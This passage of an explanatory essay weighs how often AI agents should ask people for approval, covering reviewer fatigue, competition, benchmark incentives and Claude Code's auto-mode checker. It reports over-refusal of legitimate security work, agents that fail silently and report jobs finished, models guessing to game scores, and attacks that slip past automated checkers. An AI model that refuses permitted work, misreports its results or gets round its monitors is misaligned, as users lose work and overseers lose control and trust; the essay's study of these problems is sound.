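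A company could also hire more reviewers. Nine people could split the broad threshold's 500 requests into about 56 each. If they kept the 90% catch rate, they would stop 9 dangers a day instead of 8.1, a gain worth $9,000 at $10,000 per harm, for $882 of extra reviewing time. More staff would shorten the queue and reduce fatigue, but dangerous requests would still be rare. Each of the nine would see about one a day among 56 requests, while the single reviewer at the narrow threshold sees nine among 59, so the nine might well catch less than 90%. Hiring may also be too slow where many agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight of such systems can saturate faster than people can intervene.

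More informative requests can help with distrust. In laboratory experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was valid, though the benefit depended on how much other work they had. A reviewer can judge a request that lists the files an agent would delete and whether a backup exists, but has almost no information to judge a request for permission to "run a command".

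A company may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded, because they keep approving requests. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking review times. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or do not rise as the agent's work becomes more complex, the reviewers may no longer be reading closely.

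## The case that competition removes caution

A company can work out when its AI should require human review and still be unable to keep to that threshold, because customers may leave for a rival whose product requires review less often. Pessimists about competition think this usually happens, because caution inconveniences customers every working day and they rarely notice its benefits, some of which go to other people.

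### Visible interruptions and invisible harms

Suppose a buyer tries out two coding agents on 200 tasks each. The careful agent asks for approval 100 times and makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. The looser agent asks 10 times and makes a serious mistake once in 5,000 tasks. If such a mistake costs $50,000, the careful agent is the better buy, because over 200 tasks it avoids $1,000 of expected losses and adds $180 in review costs. But there is a 94% chance that neither agent makes a serious mistake during the trial, in which case the buyer can compare them only on how often they asked for approval.

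The benefits of a refusal are even harder to see. When a chatbot refuses to answer a question about viruses, usually nobody finds out whether the person asking meant harm, whereas a reviewer who stops an agent from deleting a database learns what nearly happened.

Even a buyer who knows the risks may prefer the less cautious product, because part of the harm falls on others, which economists call an externality. In the example of an agent that proposes 1,000 actions a day, the broad threshold cost $882 a day more in reviews than the narrow one and prevented one more $10,000 harm a day. Suppose that harm is a leak of other people's data, and the company using the agent bears only $500 of it, or 5%. The company then saves $382 a day by choosing the narrow threshold, while the people whose data is leaked lose $9,500.

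Under the threshold rule, a customer who bears a share *b* of the harm wants the system to ask only when *p* exceeds *c*/(*rbL*). If the customer bears 5% of the harm, that threshold is twenty times as high as the one that would be best for everyone together.

Sellers respond to what buyers want. Imagine two firms that split $100 million a year in profit. If one loosens its threshold and the other doesn't, the looser firm wins customers worth another $20 million from its rival. A loose threshold also causes $40 million of harm a year, of which the firm responsible pays $10 million. Each firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

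| | Rival stays careful | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays careful | 50 | 30 |
| Firm loosens | 60 | 40 |

Each firm earns $10 million more by loosening, whatever its rival does. So both loosen, and each makes $40 million instead of the $50 million it would have made had both stayed careful. Other people bear $60 million of harm. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless, and both might welcome a rule that stopped them from loosening.

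### A model of a race between AI developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied a more extreme version, in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

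A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains it *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

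*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or total safety if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
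| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. A larger *μ* also helps, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. When *μ* is close to zero, the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's capability, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader that is a full point ahead can choose total safety.

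Competition over everyday products differs from this race. Many firms can share a market for years, and a firm that loosened its threshold too far can tighten it again. A robotaxi crash or a deleted database doesn't reduce every competitor's payoff to zero. Customers also won't buy a coding agent that regularly wrecks files. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, similarly objected that teams need some safety to be effective in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

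However, the model gives teams a stronger reason to be careful than a market gives companies. A team that causes a disaster in the model suffers as much as anyone else, while a software company that bears a quarter of the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it.

The point about the leader's margin probably carries over best. A firm whose product is far better than its rivals' can interrupt its customers and keep most of them, but two firms with nearly identical products have much more to gain from becoming less cautious. The model as a whole applies most directly to companies that believe whoever first builds a far more powerful system will dominate the rest.

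### Test scores that reward guessing

Developers also compete on test scores, where the penalty for caution is easier to measure. Because most tests score a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. When Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but judging by its instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

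A penalty changes the incentive. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and declining scores zero, a model with confidence *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

from a guess, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, one that is 75% sure breaks even, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2 points, which would put the break-even confidence at two thirds.) A test could also give 0.75 points for declining and nothing for an error, which creates the same incentive.

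Kalai and colleagues illustrated the problem with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table give their figures. The last three show what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties if its answers stayed the same.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
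| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a 1-point penalty | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −201 | −56 |

The model that is wrong three quarters of the time ranks higher on accuracy alone. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a 1-point penalty, a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

OpenAI intended SimpleQA to reward restraint. In *Introducing SimpleQA*, it says a good model answers as many questions as possible correctly while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. But as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accuracy often became the headline figure anyway.

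They also measured what a developer would lose by making a model more careful. They asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, then repeated the test with a safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, compared the answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer judged on accuracy would have left the safeguard out, but when each wrong answer lost a point, it improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 5 to 28.

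Stating the scoring rule in each question helped further. The safeguard then improved scores at every penalty, including zero, where the models had to answer and used the second attempt to choose the better of two answers. But without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Changing the scoring gives developers a reason to fix overconfidence but does not fix it by itself.

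### Leaderboards in 2026

Some prominent leaderboards now penalize wrong answers, though only in part. One is the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the November 2026 version gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall, and 5% to avoiding wrong answers on the same test. If a model gets half of those questions right and declines the rest, one more guess raises its expected Index score only if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

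The rest of the Index rewards restraint much less. Tests that make up half of the total weight are pass or fail, so declining scores the same as failing. In one of them, HLE-Diamond, models state their confidence, but only right answers count. In AutomationBench-AA, which carries 5% of the weight, an agent that breaks a rule gets zero for the whole task and loses any credit for work already done, but an agent that does nothing also gets zero.

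Deferral can score even worse than abstention. Under the instructions for AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects with 15% of the weight, the agent can't interact with the user and should record its assumptions. It may abandon a truly impossible task, but a developer gets no credit there for an agent that knows when to ask.

AA-Omniscience has its own leaderboard, where each wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining to answer doesn't change the score. In the November results from Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right, but it got about 5% wrong.

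It is harder to tell whether developers have responded to these penalties. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, leading models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models led because they gave few wrong answers, whereas OpenAI's and xAI's ranked where they did mostly because of their accuracy. Artificial Analysis then included the test in version 4.0 of the Index, but frequent guessing did not keep GPT-5.5 from the top. It had the highest Index score, 60, in the firm's figures as collected in spring 2026 by the blog Live in the Future, even though it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it failed to get right. OpenAI's own researchers had explained months earlier why tests encourage guessing.

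The blog puts the same rate at 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Google's rate has since fallen to 11% with Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% with Gemini 4 Argon, though on a harder set of questions. Anthropic's has risen, with Fable 5.1's scores on the same harder set implying a rate of about 69%. Google may have responded to the penalty, but developers as a group have not converged on either caution or guessing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that broader gains in safety can also reduce accuracy, and that no framework exists for weighing one against the other.

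### How the careless firm can be made to pay

Courts can make loosening unprofitable without charging firms for all the harm they cause. In the two-firm example, loosening was profitable because it won customers worth $20 million and cost the firm $10 million in damages. If courts made each firm pay more than $20 million of the $40 million in harm it caused, loosening would lose money whatever the rival did.

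Insurance can help with harms that are too rare for a buyer to notice. Over a million tasks, the careful coding agent from the trial would make about 100 serious mistakes and the looser one about 200. An insurer that covered users of both could see the difference and charge more to cover the looser one, so its buyers would pay for the extra risk upfront.

Regulation binds all the rivals at once, so a careful firm doesn't lose customers to a looser one. Armstrong and colleagues similarly propose agreements that let teams in the race they describe take more precautions than they would choose alone, along with shared technology, joint projects and mergers. They also note that secrecy about capabilities can make the race safer but interferes with the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

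Some buyers will also pay for caution. A customer who bears the full cost of a $10,000 harm, and knows how often it happens, is about $9,100 a day better off with the broad threshold and a good reviewer. Firms that compete for such customers have a reason to be careful and to build a reputation for safety.

These remedies all have limits. A company worth $1 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay for at most 2% of it from its own funds. Courts and customers can punish a firm only if they can connect the harm to its product, which is easy when an agent deletes a database but very hard when an attacker consulted five chatbots and one of them helped. A regulator may have no power over a rival in another country.

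Liability can also produce too much caution, or the wrong kind. A firm that pays for the harm its answers do, but not for the research its refusals delay, will refuse too often. If a user's approval shifts the blame to the user, the firm has a reason to request approval for everything, and reviewers get so many requests that they stop checking them.

Competition also removes caution that was never worthwhile. If the typical harm is an afternoon's lost work worth $500, the narrow threshold is better for everyone, and customers benefit when a rival offers it. Pessimists therefore have to show that the lost checks prevented more harm than they cost, as well as showing that firms are loosening their thresholds.

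Whether they are right depends largely on who bears the harm and whether anyone can trace it:

| Harm | Who bears it | Can people trace it to the product? | Likely effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer's database | Mostly the customer | Usually | Informed buyers pay for caution |
| A chatbot gives a wrong answer | Mostly the user | Only if the user checks | Guessing pays unless buyers or tests penalize errors |
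| An agent leaks other people's data | Mostly outsiders | Sometimes | Caution survives if the firm has to pay |
| A model helps someone start an epidemic | Almost everyone | Perhaps never | Caution erodes unless rules bind every rival |

Anthropic's wide safety margin for biology shows that a firm can choose caution even in the last case, though the company later narrowed that margin. But one firm's restraint does little to prevent an epidemic if a rival's model offers the help that firm withholds.

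## The case for better design: fewer, better-chosen requests

Customers dislike interruptions, and reviewers who get too many requests start to miss dangers, so a company benefits on both counts if its system can drop most of its requests and keep the few that matter. Many engineers think this is possible because designers can do more than adjust the threshold for sending a request, which only trades false alarms for misses. They can also choose which person gets a case, bundle many small decisions into one, and limit the damage that an unchecked action can do.

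### Learning to defer

Chow's machine rejected any character it read with low confidence, whether or not a person could read it better. This rule can add errors both when a system defers to a person and when it answers alone. For example, a system that reads X-rays might answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. If its confidence is 70% for one image, it sends that image to a radiologist, even if the radiologist gets only 60% of such images right. If its confidence is 92% for another, it answers alone, even if the radiologist would be right 97% of the time.

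Learning to defer replaces the fixed threshold with a comparison. The system hands over a case only when

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the system is right.

Under this rule, the system keeps the first image and hands the second to the person. To apply the rule, the system has to estimate from the person's past answers how often they are right on each kind of case.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to Madras and colleagues (2018), who objected that earlier systems ignored how well the human performs. Madras and colleagues trained a system to answer and to decide when to defer in a single process, counting the person's errors as well as the system's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then showed that the training formula did not reliably lead to the best rule, and proposed one that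 does, given enough data. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer, so a system that sorts images into ten categories scores eleven options. In training, it gets credit for "defer" only on cases that the person got right.

Training both parts together lets the system neglect the cases it will hand over and concentrate on the rest. Alves and colleagues think this is unwise in practice, because if the reviewers are away, the system has to handle the cases it is worst at.

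The basic rule also ignores workload. If one expert is better than the system at everything, that expert gets every case.

### Reviewers with limited time and attention

Alves and colleagues built DeCCaF, a method for dividing cases between an AI and human experts without exceeding any person's workload limit. One model estimates the chance that the AI is right about a case, and another estimates the same for each expert. A scheduling program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once.

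Assigning cases together matters when the best expert can't take them all. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana would get the first right 95% of the time and the second 90%, while Ben would get the first right 90% of the time and the second only 60%. If Ana takes the first case, where she is most accurate, Ben is left with the second, and they average 1.55 right answers. If Ana takes the second and Ben the first, they average 1.80.

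Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. A first model raised alerts, which DeCCaF divided between an AI and nine fraud analysts. In the main scenarios, a false alarm cost about 6% as much as a missed fraud. DeCCaF roughly matched or beat the alternatives in every scenario and cut the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average.

However, all nine analysts were simulated. Their error rates depended on the application and on the first model's score, but not on how many applications they had already seen. The AI and each analyst also received roughly a tenth of the alerts, so the gain came from matching alerts to people better. The test did not examine whether people should get fewer alerts.

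*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a person stays equally accurate throughout a session. Its method, FALCON, decides whether to defer based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already handled in that session. Each deferral makes later ones less reliable, as in the calculation for tiring reviewers, so FALCON may decide a moderately hard case itself to leave the person less tired for a harder one. It learns this by trial and error in simulated sessions, with a reward for every right answer.

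The simulated person warms up and then tires. After *n* cases, their accuracy is

*s* + (*t* − *s*)(*n*/*P*)² until *n* reaches *P*, and then

*b* + (*t* − *b*)/(1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *M*))).

Here *s* is the starting accuracy, *t* the peak and *b* the floor. Accuracy peaks after *P* cases and is halfway down to the floor after *M* cases, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. With one of the paper's sets of values and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after 10 cases. It is still 98% after 50 cases, but drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

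The designer also sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases that go to the person. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside these limits. With limits of 55% and 65%, the system ends up handling about 40% of cases itself.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, and FALCON was more accurate at every level of coverage. Averaged over all levels from 0% to 100%, its lead over the best rival was between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. On one of the four sets, they also varied how fast the person tired:

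| Simulated person | Best earlier method, average accuracy | FALCON, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy throughout | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Peaks after about 40 cases, then slowly declines | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The AI alone got 65% of these images right. When the simulated reviewer tired, sharing the work beat both the AI alone and the reviewer alone at intermediate levels of coverage. When the reviewer stayed accurate, sharing brought no such improvement. The case for FALCON therefore depends on how fast real reviewers tire, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only with simulated ones. In one test, they used a published fatigue curve from radiologists reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% of abnormalities to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the simulated expert in that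 test was looking at images of colon tissue, not mammograms.

FALCON needs an assumed fatigue curve. Mou and colleagues instead let the system watch the person's record. Their method, EDA-L2D, feeds a network the current case and whether the person got the last deferred case right, so it can send fewer cases to someone who is having a bad afternoon. They tested it on three tasks against a standard system that ignores time:

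| Task | Standard system | EDA-L2D |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting everyday images, three annotators' accuracy curves | 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% right | 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8% right |
| Finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, general cases | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, emergency cases | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Labelling abusive posts, person steadily declines | 90.7% right | 92.1% right |

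The X-ray scores measure how well the system ranks patients who have a condition above those who don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The experts in the table were simulated too, though the curves for the image task came from real annotators. For the X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated a fatigue pattern from a study of radiologists to make the methods easier to tell apart. They also replayed the annotators' actual answers, 200 from each, and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With so few answers, the 0.8-point gain can't be distinguished from chance.

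Surprisingly, the person's record contributed little. In the image task, withholding it from the network made a difference of at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned when in a session each annotator tended to slip. The record helped more when the person departed from the usual pattern, but in the tests of a temporary slump it still added less than a point. A company might get most of the benefit from a timetable that sends fewer cases late in a shift.

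These methods transfer imperfectly to agents. When a radiologist tires, the system reads the image itself, but letting an agent's risky commands run because their reviewer is tired would defeat the purpose of review, so the system has to block them or find a fresh reviewer. EDA-L2D also has to learn whether the person was right. A wrongly approved command may do damage that nobody notices for weeks, and until then the approval is recorded as correct.

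### How Claude Code chooses what reaches a person

Products mostly use simpler rules. Anthropic sorts an agent's actions by how much harm they can do and whether someone can undo them. Claude Code asked for approval by default until August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, describes how that mode treats different actions:

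| Action | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Reading files, or editing files in the project folder | Nearly always runs without a check |
| Installing software that the project already lists, or sending changes to the project's own code store | The checker normally allows it |
| Permanently destroying files that existed before the session, overwriting shared history, or changing a live service | The checker blocks it |
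| Sending sensitive data to an outside destination | The checker blocks it |
| Anything that the user has put on an "ask me" list | The user decides |

Edits in the project folder can go unchecked because Anthropic expects users to review them afterwards with version control, software that records every change to the code. Users can lift many of the checker's blocks by naming the specific action, such as the exact folder to delete. But Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. Users who want that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

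The checker reads the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has opened. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, and the file and web page contents so that an attacker can't plant instructions there for the checker. But without this information, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or guessed.

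A user can also set limits in conversation. If they write "don't push", the checker blocks pushes until they lift the limit. Anthropic warns that the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a guarantee requires a permanent rule.

Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and approving the waiting action turns auto mode back on. When nobody is there to ask, as in a scheduled overnight job, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work.

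False alarms alone should rarely trigger this return to manual approval. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's test, and the errors are independent, the chance that it blocks three given harmless actions in a row is about 6 in 100 million. Twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. But real errors cluster, and according to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the checker lacks information about the company's systems, such as which storage the company owns. An administrator can list the trusted systems once instead of answering the same question every day.

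Claude Code also lets users approve a plan instead of individual steps. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes a plan, and it normally can't edit anything until the user agrees. The user can then let auto mode carry out the plan, approve each edit by hand, or ask the agent to revise the plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely.

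That is plausible, because a plan shows where the work is heading, which a single command often doesn't. But the two rates are hard to compare. A user who rejects 3% of 40 requests during a task objects 1.2 times on average, more often than a user who sees one plan and rejects it 39% of the time. Many rejected plans are probably unsatisfactory rather than dangerous. Approving a plan also protects the user only if the agent follows it.

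A sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, is another way to avoid requests. An agent inside one can delete files or run untested programs without affecting anything outside, so the worst possible harm is small and, by the threshold rule, few actions are worth a review. The protection is strong for work that can stay inside, but a task that needs the internet or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic also calls sandboxes high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

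Together, these measures can remove most interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Its interviews with three customers also show where engineers still want to decide for themselves. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all coding but checks each comment the agent writes on a colleague's work. At Gusto, a software company, an engineer verifies every step when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their accounts are weak evidence that it works well. But their exceptions fit the sorting principle, since nobody can unsend an email, and a mistake on a live system can reach every customer.

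### Supporting and training the reviewer

Auto mode mostly reduces the reviewer's work. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi want designers to help the reviewer do that work well. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI weakens the attention and skill that good review requires.

Some of their proposals deliberately slow the reviewer down. A system could ask reviewers to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. Before a risky approval, the system could ask what assumption the approval depends on. They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's requests. If a reviewer misses one, the company can offer a break, a change of task or more training.

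For employers, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and regular practice at doing the underlying work without AI. They would also abolish targets that reward people for approving quickly, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce, and they recommend automating checks that don't need human judgement and grouping related actions into one review. But Anthropic tries to make the remaining requests rare, while Mitchell and colleagues want each one to take more thought.

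If the extra questions double the time per request to four minutes, the example agent's 59 requests at the narrow threshold take about four hours a day, which is possible. At the broad threshold, 500 requests would take 33 hours a day. The two approaches therefore work better together than either does alone, because reviewers only have time for slower reviews once the company has cut the number of requests.

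Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people like systems less when the design stops them from relying too heavily on AI. A company that adds such questions could lose customers to a rival that leaves them out, unless the employer rather than the individual user chooses the product. Managers could also use the results of planted errors to judge employees, who would then watch for those errors instead of real dangers.

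Their paper gathers evidence that reviewers' performance deteriorates, but it is a position paper and does not test the remedies on people who supervise agents. Planted errors would at least produce the missing data. If a company planted one dangerous request each working day and the reviewer caught 14 of 20 in a month, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. A few months of results from a whole team would narrow that range and give a method like EDA-L2D a record of right and wrong approvals, which ordinary work rarely provides.

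### What the checker misses and what the reviewer forgets

An automated checker stops dangerous actions without using anyone's attention. At the error rates Anthropic measured, it would block about 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions among the example agent's daily 1,000. A reviewer with a 90% catch rate would stop 8.1 at the narrow threshold, but would have to read 59 requests. In Anthropic's own experiment, the checker also caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did.

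The other 1.7 dangerous actions run without a person seeing them first. Auto mode returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks, so an action that the checker wrongly considers safe never triggers a request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was destructive but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic has tried rewording the checker's instructions but has not found a change that does more good than harm.

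Attackers can look for such gaps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker in response, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects, and its miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

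A company could catch some of the dangerous actions it misses by asking a person to review an action when two checks disagree. Anthropic's fast filter flags about 93 of the 1,000 actions, and the slower step then clears about 81 of them, including one of the dangerous ones. If those 81 went to a reviewer who caught half of the dangerous actions, the company would prevent about one harm every two days. At $2 a review, this would cost $162 a day, which is well worth it if a harm costs $10,000 but not if it costs $200. The estimate relies on rough miss rates, and the other dangerous actions that get through would still run without a person seeing them.

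A better checker also makes the reviewer's job harder. Someone who answers 59 requests a day knows what the agent is working on. But if the agent has run alone for six hours and a request arrives because the checker has blocked three actions in a row, the reviewer has to reconstruct what happened before judging the fourth. Bainbridge described the same problem for operators who step in only when something has gone wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers grew distant from the code they had to review and assumed that the agent's plan reliably predicted what it would do.

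For this reason, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But those reviewers may be out of practice if the checker handles everything else.

Some extra requests may therefore be worthwhile even when the system doesn't need the answer. Mou and colleagues note that a system that rarely defers can't find out when a tired expert has recovered, so they suggest deferring occasionally to check. FALCON's lower limit could serve a similar purpose, although Zhang and colleagues use it to control coverage. Five practice cases a week, at four minutes each, would take a reviewer 20 minutes, compared with nearly ten hours a week for the 59 daily requests at the narrow threshold.

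## How much useful work does caution cost?

Supporters of frequent checks see a needless refusal as a small nuisance, while people worried about competition think it drives customers away. Which view is closer to the truth depends on how much useful work caution prevents. AI companies and researchers have published some figures, but these figures measure different things.

### Refusals, weaker answers and lost time

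Outright refusals are the easiest form of lost usefulness to count. Degraded answers, which leave out the useful part, are harder to count because someone has to judge how much is missing. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale, on which 1 is a direct answer, 2 is a hedged or partial answer, 3 is a plain refusal, and 5 means the model also refuses safe requests close to the one it turned down. A researcher who counts scores of 2 and above as refusals will report a higher refusal rate than one who starts at 3.

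A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model, so the user loses the difference in capability between the two models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100 on a test of senior engineering work and Opus 4.8 scored 63. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gap was a little over seven points. A fallback can therefore hurt programming help much more than answers to factual questions.

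Lost time rarely appears in published figures. A user who rewords a blocked request in two minutes loses about $2 worth of time. A refusal at the start of an agent's overnight job may waste the whole night. Users can also lose money. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (word fragments), a blocked request that includes 100,000 tokens of earlier conversation could cost $1.

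### Why one classifier can have several rates

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Suppose they triggered in exactly 5%, each session had 20 requests, and blocks came at random points. The classifiers would have blocked about one request in 400. But a block switches the conversation to a weaker model, where it stays unless the user changes it back, so the weaker model would answer about ten times that many requests.

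The share of users affected depends on whether the blocks keep hitting the same people. If everyone has 40 sessions a month, the same safeguards produce all of these rates:

| What the developer counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Requests that the classifiers block | 0.26% |
| Requests that the weaker model answers | 2.6% |
| Sessions with a fallback | 5% |
| Users with a fallback that month, if blocks hit the same people every time | 5% |
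| Users with a fallback that month, if blocks fall evenly | 87% |

In real use, blocks are concentrated in certain users and tasks, partly because some people work on blocked subjects all day. Anthropic also checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent that opens hundreds of files has more chances to trigger a classifier than a person asking one question.

A refusal can also make later refusals more likely. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by inserting earlier refusals into an agent's history and then giving it ordinary tasks. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, refused 0.6% of the tasks with no earlier refusals in its history and 12.8% with 20. The effect varied a lot between models, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models never refused more than 1% of them.

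### Requests from students defending real systems

At the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to AI models during the competition (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026, *Defensive Refusal Bias*). The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

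The models refused most often where the students most needed help. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off a system's weak points, and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests about reading logs. If refusals were independent, an agent that had to analyse an attacker's software and then harden the system would get through both steps without a refusal only 37% of the time. A student can reword a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the job as finished.

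The models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", which is 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of requests contained such a word and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without one. The paper also reports that attack words and claims of authorization together predicted refusals barely better than chance, while a measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have reacted to how much a request resembled harmful ones in general. They refused students who said they were authorized more often than those who didn't, 21.8% of the time against 11.6%.

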